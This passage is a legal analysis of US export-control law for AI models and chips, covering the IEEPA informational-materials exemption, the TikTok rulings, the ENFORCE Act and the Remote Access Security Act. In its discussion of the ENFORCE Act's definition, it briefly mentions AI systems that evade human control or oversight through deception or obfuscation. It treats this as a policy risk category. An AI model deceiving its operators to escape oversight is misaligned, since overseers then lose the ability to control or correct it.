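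ECRA gave the regulations a permanent basis in 2018 but kept the limit. Under section 4813(b) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, BIS may not use ECRA to restrict the export of any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The *Harvard Law Review* essay on Anthropic's models describes the exemption as a limit the EAR lacks, but it does not discuss this section. The section covers exports and other transfers of items but does not mention BIS's separate power over what US persons do, such as working for a foreign intelligence service.

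The exemption is potentially stronger than the EAR's exclusion for published material, because BIS wrote that exclusion and could rewrite it, whereas only Congress can repeal the exemption. The exemption also does not require the owner to have already published the material.

### A reference to a repealed law

ECRA repealed the 1979 Act except for three sections on sanctions, which remain in the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* chapter. IEEPA still refers to the repealed Sections 5 and 6, so it is unclear what its exception for controlled exports now covers.

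Read literally, the exception for items controlled under the repealed section covers nothing, because BIS can no longer control anything under that section. The exemption would then protect every export of information that the espionage laws do not cover. Because ECRA adopts the exemption, BIS could no longer require a licence to export blueprints for missile parts. Congress can hardly have intended this, since ECRA defines technology as information and orders the President to control it.

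A court could avoid that result by relying on ECRA's transition provisions, in the same title of the U.S. Code. These kept existing export rules in force until BIS changed them. Items already on the control list in August 2018 might therefore still fall within the exception, while items that BIS added later would not. BIS first listed model weights in January 2025, so the exemption would protect them if they count as informational materials. But this reading would also oddly let BIS control the designs for an old kind of chip but not for a new kind that it listed in 2023.

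The government would want a court to read the reference as meaning ECRA, which replaced the 1979 Act. It could cite *Information and informational materials*, a definition that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) uses in one sanctions programme. The definition excludes items that were controlled under section 5 in April 1994 "or that thereafter become" controlled. The Treasury therefore expected the exception to cover new listings, although its definition also refers only to the 1979 Act.

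The transition provisions give challengers a good reply. They update references elsewhere in the law to the old Act's findings about countries that support terrorism, but not IEEPA's reference to sections 5 and 6. Congress evidently knew how to update a reference when it wanted to. The government's reading is also circular, because ECRA would forbid BIS to control whatever the exemption protects, while the exemption would not protect whatever BIS controls for national security. The limit in ECRA would then have very little effect.

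Courts would probably still accept some version of the government's reading, because a literal reading would end most controls on technical information. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill on AI models, would have replaced the reference with one to ECRA, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Even with that change, the exception would cover only exports that are actually controlled. BIS has withdrawn its list entry for model weights, so the government could not use that entry to take the weights outside the exemption.

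### What the government ordered in 2020

The judges in the TikTok cases had to decide what counts as regulating information indirectly. They did not have to resolve the issues above, because nobody claimed that TikTok videos were on the control list.

In May 2019 President Trump declared an emergency over communications technology from foreign adversaries. In August 2020 he used that declaration to order the Commerce Department to list forbidden transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. Commerce listed five. The first, due to start on 27 September, barred app stores from offering TikTok or its updates. The other four, due to start on 12 November, barred companies from hosting the app, speeding up delivery of its content or carrying its traffic under direct contracts, and barred developers from using its code in other software in the United States. Commerce did not forbid individuals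 to use TikTok, but the app would have stopped working. The government said it wanted to keep Americans' data from China and prevent China from spreading propaganda.

TikTok sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, and three people who made popular videos on the app sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on the day it was due to start. In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions nationwide on 30 October. On 7 December, Nichols blocked the four prohibitions he had not already blocked.

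Both judges readily found that users were exchanging informational materials, since their videos resembled the films, artworks and news feeds on the statutory list. The government mainly argued that it had restricted only deals between businesses. Nichols answered that the exemption covers commercial trade and indirect regulation. He compared TikTok to a news wire, which is on the list even though it mainly carries reports to other people. The government also invoked the exception for espionage, but Nichols did not think users' films and photographs were defence secrets.

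The government warned that this reading would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for foreign media companies. Nichols saw some merit in the argument but could not reconcile it with the statute. Beetlestone replied that Congress had created such a zone.

Nichols also found in December that Commerce had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not considered whether selling TikTok would solve the problem. A company could not easily use that argument against BIS, because ECRA exempts it from that kind of review.

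### Purpose or effect

The judges disagreed about how to tell an indirect regulation from an incidental burden. Both discussed *Walsh v. Brady* (1991), in which a businessman wanted to travel to Cuba to arrange imports of political posters. The D.C. Circuit upheld the travel restrictions that stopped him, deferring to the government's view that travel was too remote from importing posters. It also noted that the restrictions were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency.

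In his December opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nichols concluded from *Walsh* that whether the exemption applies depends on the government's goals. In his example, the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its deliveries, even though this would also stop the news, but it could not cut off the paper's banks or ink suppliers in order to stop Russian propaganda. The TikTok restrictions failed because government documents listed the flow of images, videos and propaganda among the restrictions' targets.

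Beetlestone thought the government's purpose was irrelevant. Before 1988, officials had defended restrictions on publications by saying the restrictions had a broader commercial purpose, and Congress had added the word "indirectly" to stop this. She looked instead at the effect of the TikTok restrictions, which would have stopped over 100 million Americans from exchanging videos with some 600 million users abroad. She accepted that some effects would be too remote to count, but did not think this one was.

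Beetlestone's reading fits the history better, but Nichols's is easier to apply to ordinary sanctions, which nearly always make it harder for someone to communicate. Neither ruling settled the question, because both judges issued only preliminary injunctions. Beetlestone required only a reasonable probability that the plaintiffs would win, which can be less than an even chance. On appeal in Nichols's case, the government argued that its real target was data such as users' locations and browsing histories, and that users could post the same videos elsewhere (Jeydel and Egan, 2021, *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*). President Biden revoked the TikTok order in June 2021, and the government dropped its appeals before any appeals court ruled on the question.

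### Would it protect a downloadable model?

TikTok won because its users exchanged informational materials, and neither judge decided whether the app's own code qualified. A company that publishes model weights would have to show that the weights themselves qualify.

The exemption's text supports a reasonable argument that it covers model weights. It applies to "any information", in any format, and the official report on the 1994 amendment described it as applying regardless of the type of information. BIS strengthened the argument by classifying weights as "technology", which is by definition information. The government avoided this problem with encryption because President Clinton's 1996 order, reprinted in the U.S. Code, directed officials not to treat encryption software as technology. The government could argue, as it did then, that it controls weights for what they do, but BIS's classification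 would weaken that argument.

The government could also cite the 1994 report, which explained the amendment as a way to stop embargoes from restricting information that the First Amendment protects. If weights are not speech, a court might conclude that Congress did not mean to protect them. However, the amendment's text has no such limit, and courts usually favor the text of a law over a committee report.

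Whether the exemption applies may depend as much on how the company supplies the model as on what the weights are. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a case about a chemical engineer who had marketed software to Iran, the Third Circuit upheld a Treasury rule that excludes from the exemption materials "not fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. Beetlestone explained that the Third Circuit was distinguishing mass-produced materials from those made to one buyer's specifications. An open-weight model belongs with the mass-produced materials because everyone who downloads it gets the same file, but a model that an American company trains to order for a Chinese bank does not.

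A licence requirement for exporting weights would regulate the weights directly, so if they are informational materials and no exception applies, it would fail under either judge's approach. The judges' disagreement would matter for less direct measures, such as a president using IEEPA to stop American websites from hosting a Chinese open-weight model. Beetlestone would ask whether the order kept Americans from obtaining informational materials, and Nichols would ask why the president issued it. Under Nichols's approach, an order meant to keep out hidden security flaws might survive, but one meant to keep out Chinese propaganda in the model's answers probably would not. Controls on chips should be safe under both approaches, because selling a chip is even further from exchanging information than travelling to Cuba to buy posters.

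### Models that users reach over the internet

The exemption could matter most when a foreign user sends questions to a model in the United States, because BIS's authority is weakest there. IEEPA covers transactions generally, including the services that ECRA's definition of an item leaves out. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, and the government has also used it to make cloud companies keep certain records, according to the Brookings Institution. A president who wanted to stop Chinese companies from using American models might therefore turn to IEEPA, and would then have to deal with the exemption.

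The model's answers are plainly information, and they cross the border. But the model creates each answer anew for one user, so under *Amirnazmi* the government could argue that the answers are custom-made material outside the exemption. Nichols was more sceptical of the Treasury rule, which he thought went too far in allowing every restriction on services that help to create information, whatever the restriction's purpose. One company, Legion Legaltech, raised the exemption in its June 2026 lawsuit over the order against Anthropic's models.

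The older protection for personal communications would probably help less. Nichols held that TikTok messages qualified, even though TikTok profited from them, because the people communicating did not transfer anything of value to each other. But a chatbot subscriber pays the company that supplies the answers, so something of value does pass between them.

### Two bills on foreign apps

After the TikTok rulings, some members of Congress wanted to give the government clearer power over foreign apps, and they introduced two bills in early 2023. Both were mainly about foreign technology in the United States and the data it collects, and neither would have given BIS power over exports of American models. They are relevant here because they would have avoided the exemption in different ways.

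Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the Deterring America's Technological Adversaries Act, or DATA Act (H.R. 1153), in February 2023. It would have amended IEEPA so that the exemption no longer covered sensitive personal data. It would also have required the Treasury to bar Americans from dealing with anyone who knowingly provided or might transfer such data to foreign persons under Chinese influence, and the President to impose sanctions on some companies behind Chinese-influenced apps. The committee approved the bill by 24 votes to 16, and every Democrat present voted against it. Democrats complained that Republicans had rushed the bill and that its broad wording could harm companies in allied countries. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that banning TikTok would violate Americans' free speech. The full House never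 voted on the bill.

The RESTRICT Act (S. 686) would have left the exemption in place and created a separate power that did not depend on IEEPA. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Thune, a Republican, introduced it in March 2023 with White House support. The Commerce Department could have blocked or set conditions on transactions involving communications technology from six countries, including China and Russia, if it found an unacceptable risk. That power might have covered a popular Chinese chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other critics objected to the bill's vague terms, its limits on judicial review and its criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Some feared that people could go to prison for using a virtual private network to reach a banned app, though the sponsors denied targeting individual users. The bill never got a committee vote, and both bills lapsed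 in January 2025.

Like the RESTRICT Act, the 2024 law that the Supreme Court upheld in *TikTok v. Garland* did not rely on IEEPA, so the exemption did not apply. The case was about the First Amendment.

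## The ENFORCE Act, a bill to let Commerce control AI models

The ENFORCE Act would have let the government require a licence before an American company exported an AI model that could threaten national security, and before any American helped to build or run one. The DATA Act and the RESTRICT Act dealt instead with foreign technology coming into the United States. Representative McCaul introduced the ENFORCE Act as H.R. 8315 on 8 May 2024. His first co-sponsors were John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, and Susan Wild, a Democrat on McCaul's own committee.

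The select committee had recommended the previous December that Congress require general controls on AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bipartisan Bill Could Expand BIS Export Control Authority for AI*. The Biden administration also had preliminary plans to control exports of the most advanced proprietary models, whose developers keep the weights private. The bill was meant to "bulletproof" any such rules against legal challenges, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports*. BIS issued a rule on model weights in January 2025 without a new statute, which raises the question of how much of the power in the bill it already had.

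### Which AI systems the bill covered

U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024) borrows its definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. The bill defines an "artificial intelligence system" as any software or hardware that implements artificial intelligence, including model weights. If ECRA had included that definition, a company could hardly have argued that model weights fall outside ECRA because a file of numbers is neither software nor technology.

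The definition's wording leans towards treating model weights as software, but it would not have settled whether they are software or technology. It would therefore have left open whether a laboratory makes a deemed export when it shows weights to a foreign employee.

Even a spam filter is an AI system in this sense, so the bill limits its new powers to any "covered artificial intelligence system". A system is covered if it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to US national security and foreign policy. The bill gives three examples of how a system might do this.

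The first is by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" to designing, making, acquiring or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A chatbot that could guide a biology student through growing a dangerous virus would probably qualify, but one that only repeated a textbook probably would not, because the student could read the textbook instead.

The second example is a system that enables cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting security flaws in a wide range of targets. The third is a system that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. It is unclear whether this means a model that deceives its own operators, one that helps a person hide something from the authorities, or both.

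The bill introduces these with the words "such as by", so they are only examples. BIS could have treated a model as covered because it posed some other serious risk, for instance by being good at planning military operations.

The definition would have covered a model with a dangerous capability even if it had safeguards, such as a model that can explain how to make nerve gas but has been trained to refuse. It would also have covered a model that people could reasonably expect to have a dangerous capability, for example because it performs as well as another model in which that capability emerged unexpectedly. This would have let BIS act before anyone had tested the model for that capability. Cremean objects that it could also have covered models still under development.

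The sponsors took most of the definition from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models", but they made it broader. They dropped the order's minimum size of tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights). They added experts to the order's first example, which was about help for non-experts. They also replaced the order's reference to models that someone could "easily" modify to make them dangerous with any model that "could foreseeably be modified" in that way.

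Within a year, the Commerce Department would have had to replace this interim definition with its own, after consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and then update it as necessary. Representative Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, told the committee that this would let the administration seek public comment and get the scope right, The Register reported. But the bill did not require public comment, and ECRA exempts BIS from the general law that requires agencies to seek it. The final definition did not have to resemble the interim one. Officials had to consider "technical and non-technical factors", including whatever would best promote national security. These criteria are very broad, so Congress would have left the scope of the law mostly to the agency that was to enforce it.

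### The power to require licences

Section 4 of the bill closely follows an existing part of ECRA. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, the President must require US persons to get a licence to export nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and a few related items. The bill uses the same language for covered AI systems but changes "shall" to "may". Even if Congress had passed the bill, companies would have needed no new licences unless BIS acted.

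The copied language would have let the President require a licence for covered systems "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter". The President could then have controlled published software without BIS first having to rewrite the exclusion for it.

The bill did not name China or any other country, so BIS could have required a licence for exports to Canada. It extended the same powers to "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government identifies as essential to national security. ECRA already has a procedure for identifying these technologies, in which several departments take part and the public can comment. The bill listed covered AI systems separately, so BIS could have controlled a model without going through that procedure first.

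### The power over Americans' work

Section 3 would have added covered AI systems to the closed list of subjects on which ECRA lets the government control what US persons do. Section 4 would have let the government require a licence for any activity that "may support" the design, development, production, use or operation of a covered system, or services relating to one.

The sponsors had Chinese laboratories in mind. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary, BIS could have required leading American laboratories to run security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military. But the clause covered US persons who support the development of a covered model even if no foreigner is involved, so it would have applied to an engineer in Seattle improving one for her American employer. Read literally, the bill would have let the President require licenses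 for developing advanced AI inside the United States. A court would probably have resisted that reading, since ECRA is a law about exports and its existing clause on missiles is just as broad. Still, it would have been better for the bill to exclude purely domestic work explicitly.

The same clause could have closed the widest gap in BIS's authority, which is foreigners' use of models over the internet. A company that runs a model for a user in Shanghai may not be exporting it, but plainly supports its use and provides a service relating to it. For a covered model, BIS could have required a licence without showing that anything had crossed a border. The sponsors' summary does not mention this use, although it would have changed the law more than most of their examples.

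### The change to IEEPA

Section 5 would have changed the exemption for informational materials to refer to section 1754 of ECRA instead of the repealed 1979 law. BIS keeps its control list and requires licences under section 1754.

This change, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee described as an update, would also have removed a limit. Under the existing wording, a control imposed for foreign policy reasons overrides the exemption only if it serves nonproliferation or counter-terrorism. The bill would have let any control under section 1754 override it. For example, if BIS required a licence for technical information about police surveillance in order to protect human rights abroad, the exemption might still cover that information under the existing wording, but would not under the bill's.

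The change mattered most for open-weight models. A company that publishes weights can argue that BIS may not restrict them because they are informational materials. Under the bill, BIS could have required a licence for the model, which would then have been "otherwise controlled" and outside the exemption. Reuters reported that the bill would remove obstacles to regulating open models, and noted that Chinese developers relied heavily on them. In March 2024 Chinese state media had quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research laboratory, as stating that most Chinese models were built on Llama, Meta's open-weight models.

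McCaul gave a different account when his committee considered the bill. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024), he described it as a way to control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". The bill as introduced has no exception for open models, and The Register could not find one either. He may have been predicting how BIS would use the power. The change to IEEPA would also have helped BIS control closed models, because the exemption can protect information that its owner has never published. But the introduced text would not have stopped a later administration from applying the law to open models.

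The introduced bill left in place one related restriction, in ECRA's section on emerging technologies, which bars BIS from using that section to control technology that IEEPA exempts. A control under that section might not count as one under section 1754, so the exemption might still have blocked it. A version of the bill that McCaul put forward in June 2024 would have rewritten this restriction too.

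### One model sold and one model posted

Suppose an American company trains a model to write ordinary business software. The model is poor at finding security flaws, but a skilled team could make it good at it with a few weeks of further training on examples of attacks. The company wants to sell the weights to a bank in Shanghai under a contract that forbids the bank from retraining or sharing them.

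The model does not have a dangerous capability now, so it is covered only if it "could foreseeably be modified" to have one. The bill does not specify who has to foresee the modification, how likely it must be, or how much effort it may take. The company would argue that a bank has no reason to build a hacking tool and has promised not to. BIS could reply that the definition concerns what someone could do with the system, regardless of who buys it, and that any competent team could retrain this model. BIS's reading fits the wording better, although the company's reading gives more meaning to the word "foreseeably".

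If the model is covered and BIS requires a licence, the company must apply for one. BIS can then investigate the bank and refuse the licence, or grant it with conditions, such as storing the weights securely. If the model is not covered, the company can normally sell it to the bank without a licence.

If the company instead posts the same weights online for anyone to download, it does not know who the users will be, so it cannot rely on the buyer's character. Some users will certainly retrain the model, and a few may be hackers or work for a foreign government. The company would find it hard to argue that it could not foresee this. The word "foreseeably" therefore covers more cases for open models, even though the definition is the same.

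The bill dropped the word "easily" from the executive order's definition, and that could have widened its reach. People can often strip the safeguards from an open model with few resources, but adding a new capability can take much more data, computing power and skill. The bill could have covered a model that only a well-funded government laboratory could make dangerous, while the executive order might not have. As The Register pointed out, developers routinely adapt models such as Llama 2 by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), so one could argue that the bill covered many of the most popular models.

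BIS could not vet the posted model's users or hold them to licence conditions, so in practice it would be deciding whether the company could publish at all. This would raise the problem of prior restraint, and the bill had no deadlines or court appeals to reduce it. Refusing a licence after publication would achieve little, since people would already have copies.

A developer would have had to decide whether its model was covered before posting it. Uncertainty about this alone might have discouraged publication, because wilful violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison. BIS could have reduced the uncertainty by listing the covered models or setting a measurable threshold in its final definition.

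### Did BIS lack the authority?

The sponsors argued that BIS could stop exports of chips but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems. Without the bill, they said, an American company could sell dangerous AI systems to Chinese companies, and American researchers could help Chinese laboratories build systems for making bioweapons or hacking American infrastructure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee claimed there would be "no way for BIS to respond" in either case.

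The first example was factually correct in May 2024. BIS had not put model weights on its control list, so a company could usually have sold a model to a Chinese business without applying for a licence. But this was mainly because BIS had not acted. ECRA already covered software and technology as well as goods, and it does not exclude programs or files because they contain AI.

There was some doubt about whether BIS had the authority to control model weights. *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024), a defence of the bill from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, identified weights as the problem. Johnson, Galan and colleagues, four lawyers at the firm Snell & Wilmer, wrote in *The ENFORCE Act* that BIS "arguably lacks" authority over AI systems. A company might have challenged a control on this ground, but it would probably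 have lost, because it would have had to persuade a court that weights are neither software nor information needed to use a model.

Krishnamoorthi went further than McCaul, claiming in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill Giving Admin Authority to Export Control* that the government could not stop the Chinese military, or companies that the Communist Party directly controls, from acquiring AI systems that could aid cyberattacks. He was wrong about the military, because ECRA already let the government control US persons' work for any foreign military service, although BIS had applied that power only to military intelligence.

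The second example was also only partly right. ECRA already covered Americans' activities relating to biological weapons, so BIS could have restricted a researcher who knowingly helped a Chinese laboratory develop AI for making them. It could also have restricted work on hacking tools for Chinese intelligence. But it had no clear power over an American who improved a general-purpose model at a commercial laboratory in Beijing, even if the model might later be useful for hacking. The bill would have closed this gap for covered systems.

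The bill would thus have changed least in its sponsors' favourite case, the sale of a private model to a Chinese company, where it would mostly have removed doubt about Commerce's existing authority. It would have added power over Americans' work for foreign commercial laboratories, services such as running a model for foreign users, and published models that the regulations leave out. Its change to IEEPA would have confirmed what a court would probably have held about national security controls, and would have strengthened controls with other purposes.

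Removing doubt would still have helped BIS. In *TikTok v. Garland* the Supreme Court deferred to a specific judgment Congress had made about China, and a statute that named AI models would have given BIS a similar judgment to cite. But it would not have required BIS to use the power. The administration that withdrew the rule on model weights in May 2025 could have done so just as easily if the bill had passed.

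### Objections from industry and open-source advocates

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies and associations, asked the committee not to advance the bill. In *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), SIIA supported the aim of keeping dangerous systems from adversaries but expressed "grave concerns" about requiring licences for AI models. It expected licences to delay American releases, which would help foreign companies that faced fewer safety and security rules. It feared that the United States would then lose influence over how other countries govern AI.

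The Foundation for American Innovation replied that the bill imposed no new restrictions and let BIS tailor any controls to specific threats. This fairly answers the charge that the bill itself would have slowed releases, but it is less reassuring about what BIS might do later. Johnson and colleagues expected BIS to use the new powers, judging by how it had used its existing ones against China in 2022.

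SIIA also argued that licensing suited encryption programs better than AI, because AI systems are "constantly learning and adapting" and never reach a finished version. This is mostly mistaken, because a model's weights do not change unless someone trains them further, and encryption programs have new versions too. Developers do update and fine-tune their models often, though, which would still have complicated licensing. BIS would have had to decide which changes required a new licence, and the bill gave it no guidance.

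The association made a better point when it noted that experts had no agreed baselines for evaluating the risks in the bill, so a company could not have known how much help with a weapon "substantially" lowers the barrier. It wanted Congress to wait for the reporting system under Executive Order 14110 and for the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body, to develop better tests. The reporting system did not last, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

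The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and New America's Open Technology Institute wrote to the committee on 21 May. They warned that the bill would let the Commerce Department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, since anything a developer posts online is available abroad (ACLU, 2024).

The groups did not expect the existing exclusion for published software to solve the problem. It covers software that people can redistribute without restriction, but many models described as open come with conditions, such as a ban on harmful uses or a limit to research. Those models might not count as "published" even though anyone could download them. A developer that forbade misuse could have less protection than one that set no conditions.

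The groups also objected on First Amendment grounds. The bill covered whole AI systems, including their source code, which the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger* to be protected, so it would raise a First Amendment issue even if courts decided that weights are not protected. The groups contrasted the bill's open-ended definition with the State Department's controls on "technical data", which appeals courts had upheld and which cover only information needed to design, make or operate weapons. They also said they knew of no evidence that AI appreciably increased the risk of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of human control. That claim concerned the models of early 2024, but a court would look at evidence about the models BIS was trying to control when the case arose. The argument about the definition does not depend on how capable the models are.

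Despite these criticisms, the groups made a modest request. They wanted the bill, or a committee report explaining it, to direct BIS to ensure that the exclusion for published software covered open AI systems. If McCaul did not intend to affect open models, he could have agreed to this without giving up much. But the exemption would have left a large gap, because the law could not have stopped Chinese research institutions linked to the military from using open models. Cremean describes a later Reuters report that such institutions had used Llama to build a tool for gathering and processing intelligence.

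Cremean thought the definition could also cover everyday products such as face recognition, which airports and banks use to identify people but armies can use to track them. The bill required a "serious risk", so it probably would not have covered most commercial face recognition, but exporters would have had to make that judgment. She also worried that universities might need licences before foreign students could work with controlled models. She suggested controlling particular dangerous uses, or blocking access to the underlying models while letting companies sell applications abroad.

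The bill's supporters sometimes described it as narrower than it was. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the bill focused "only on the most advanced" systems and on exports to "foreign entities of concern". The introduced text has no threshold for how advanced a system must be and no limit on the destination. The sponsors claimed in their press release that the bill would give BIS no authority over existing systems, but the definition does not exempt them. The foundation's best argument was that the most advanced models would soon cost billions of dollars to produce but almost nothing to move across a border, so a control imposed after the transfer would be useless. That is a good reason to give BIS the power in advance, but it does not explain why the definition had to be so broad.

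### The vote and the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had planned to consider the bill on 16 May 2024 (*Full Committee Markup Notice*, 2024) but did not vote until 22 May, when it approved an amended version by 43 votes to 3. McCaul compared AI to the Manhattan Project and cited an industry poll in which 64 per cent of respondents supported the bill's main provisions. The committee's announcement does not name the three members who voted against the bill or give their reasons. Congress did not publish the amended version among the bill's official texts, and Open States, a website that tracks legislation, lists only the text as introduced.

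The bill eventually had eleven co-sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315*. They included Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, and Brian Mast, the Republican who succeeded McCaul as chairman in 2025.

The full House never voted on the bill. In June McCaul tried to attach its text to the annual defence bill. The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor, and its *House Report 118-551* (2024) limited them to a fixed list. The defence act that President Biden signed in December did not contain the ENFORCE Act, which lapsed in January 2025.

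McCaul proposed changes to export licensing again in June 2026, in an amendment to that year's defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (McCaul, 2026) was meant to make BIS more open about its existing powers, and would not have given it power over AI models. It dealt with is-informed letters, the notices BIS sends to single companies. Once BIS had granted a licence under such a letter, it would have had 60 days to publish the letter or a matching rule, or the letter would have lapsed. The amendment would also have set up a committee of outside experts to advise BIS on computing, including AI.

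In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026), which had approved the ENFORCE Act, also voted 37 to 7 for H.R. 6996, a bill to help American companies sell AI systems and computing hardware around the world.

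## The Remote Access Security Act, and the renting of chips through the cloud

For years, Chinese companies barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. For example, a company could open an account with a data centre in Malaysia, send its program and data over the internet, and download the finished AI model some weeks later, without the chips leaving Malaysia. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*, firms including Megaspeed International of Singapore filled data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

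US officials also suspect Megaspeed of passing the chips themselves to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. That would be smuggling, which export law already forbade. The law did not forbid renting, because BIS interpreted its rules to mean that the data centre was providing a service and exporting nothing. The House of Representatives voted in 2024, and again in January 2026, to give BIS power over remote access. Neither bill had become law when BIS issued its own rule in November 2026.

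### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS set out its view in advisory opinions, which explain how the rules apply to particular facts. In January 2009 it concluded that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer could still be an exporter. For example, an engineer who uses rented computers to work out a controlled design and then sends the design abroad has exported it, but the company that owns the computers has not.

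The 2011 opinion concerned foreign nationals who work for a cloud company and maintain servers holding customers' controlled technical files. BIS concluded that the company did not need deemed-export licences for these employees, because it was not the exporter of its customers' files. In a 2014 opinion, BIS considered programs that customers run on a company's servers without downloading them, and found "no export of software". Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) credits the 2014 opinion with helping the online software industry grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer's visit as a possible export.

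None of the opinions was about AI chips, which BIS began to restrict only in 2022. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, also points out that the opinions depended on particular facts, dealt with providers and not customers, and were never meant as a complete set of rules. BIS could have withdrawn them without asking Congress, but this alone would not have given it power over renting, since ECRA covers exports of items, and renting out a chip that stays in Malaysia does not export it.

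An American cloud company could rent thousands of chips to an ordinary Chinese AI laboratory without a licence, but it still needed one if it knew that its customer worked for Chinese military intelligence.

### From the CLOUD AI Act to H.R. 2683

Representatives Jeff Jackson and Mike Lawler introduced the CLOUD AI Act (H.R. 4683) in July 2023. It would have restricted US persons' support for the remote use of chips listed under 3A090 and 4A090 by entities in China or Macau. The bill covered only those chips and places, and it would not have covered a foreign data-centre company that involved no Americans. It never got a committee vote.

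Lawler's next bill, the *Remote Access Security Act* (H.R. 8152; U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), was broader. It would have added remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control, alongside exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The House passed the bill on 9 September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it and it lapsed in January 2025.

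Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it the same month by 51 votes to 0, and the House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The definition of remote access changed considerably between versions. According to Latham & Watkins, the 2024 version included access to quantum computers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which Lawler introduced in April of that year, contained no examples and no test of risk. It covered any access by a foreign person, over a network, to an item under US jurisdiction in a different location, plus "any other form of access" that the Commerce Secretary chose to add by regulation. Nearly every American program and computer is under US jurisdiction, so this would have included, for example, a Canadian accountant using an American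 online spreadsheet.

The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* that passed in 2026 is narrower. It drops the Secretary's power to add other forms of access, and it covers access to an item only if the Secretary has found that using the item "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy.

### How the House text would work

This risk finding is the bill's main limit, but it is a loose one. The risk need only be possible, and the text does not require the Secretary to publish the finding or the evidence for it. The text is unclear, but one finding could probably cover a whole class of items, such as every chip listed under 3A090, because the bill would be hard to administer otherwise. The bill names no country and sets no minimum amount of computing power, so BIS could apply it to a German bank or to the rental of a single chip.

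The bill would also cover foreign persons inside the United States. A Chinese graduate student in Boston who logs in to a computer in Virginia is a foreign person using a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". BIS could exempt such cases in its regulations, and would no doubt exempt many of them.

The House also added a requirement about state of mind. Access must take place on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Grammatically, this describes the foreign user, but the drafters more likely meant a provider that fails to check who its customers are, since users rarely gain access through negligence. BIS can already impose civil penalties for many unlicensed exports without proving fault, so the phrase may protect a careful provider that a customer has deceived. The bill does not change the standard for criminal cases, so a merely careless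 provider would not face prison.

Under the bill, licences would be required only after BIS wrote regulations specifying which items, users and uses need one. BIS would have to keep the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee informed of its plans, the security risk, how the regulations address that risk and what they may cost the economy. The committees could not veto the regulations.

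ECRA forbids BIS to restrict exports protected by IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, and the bill would also extend that limit to remote access. BIS therefore could not control a foreign reader's use of an American newspaper archive. The limit would do little to protect chip rentals, because the customer is using a machine rather than informational materials. It could matter more for AI models that foreigners use online, which the bill's definition of remote access might also cover.

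### The bill in the Senate

Senators Dave McCormick (R) and Ron Wyden (D) introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Tom Cotton (R) and Chris Coons (D) co-sponsored it.

Unlike the House text, the Senate bill gives examples of the access it is meant to cover. They include using an item to train AI models that could help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, or models capable of offensive cyber operations or of surveillance that would undermine human rights. These examples would give BIS and the courts some guidance about Congress's concerns, but would not necessarily limit BIS to those cases.

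In March 2026 both bills were with the Senate Banking Committee. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), a mid-November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, described Lawler's bill only as having passed the House. Both bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June 2026.

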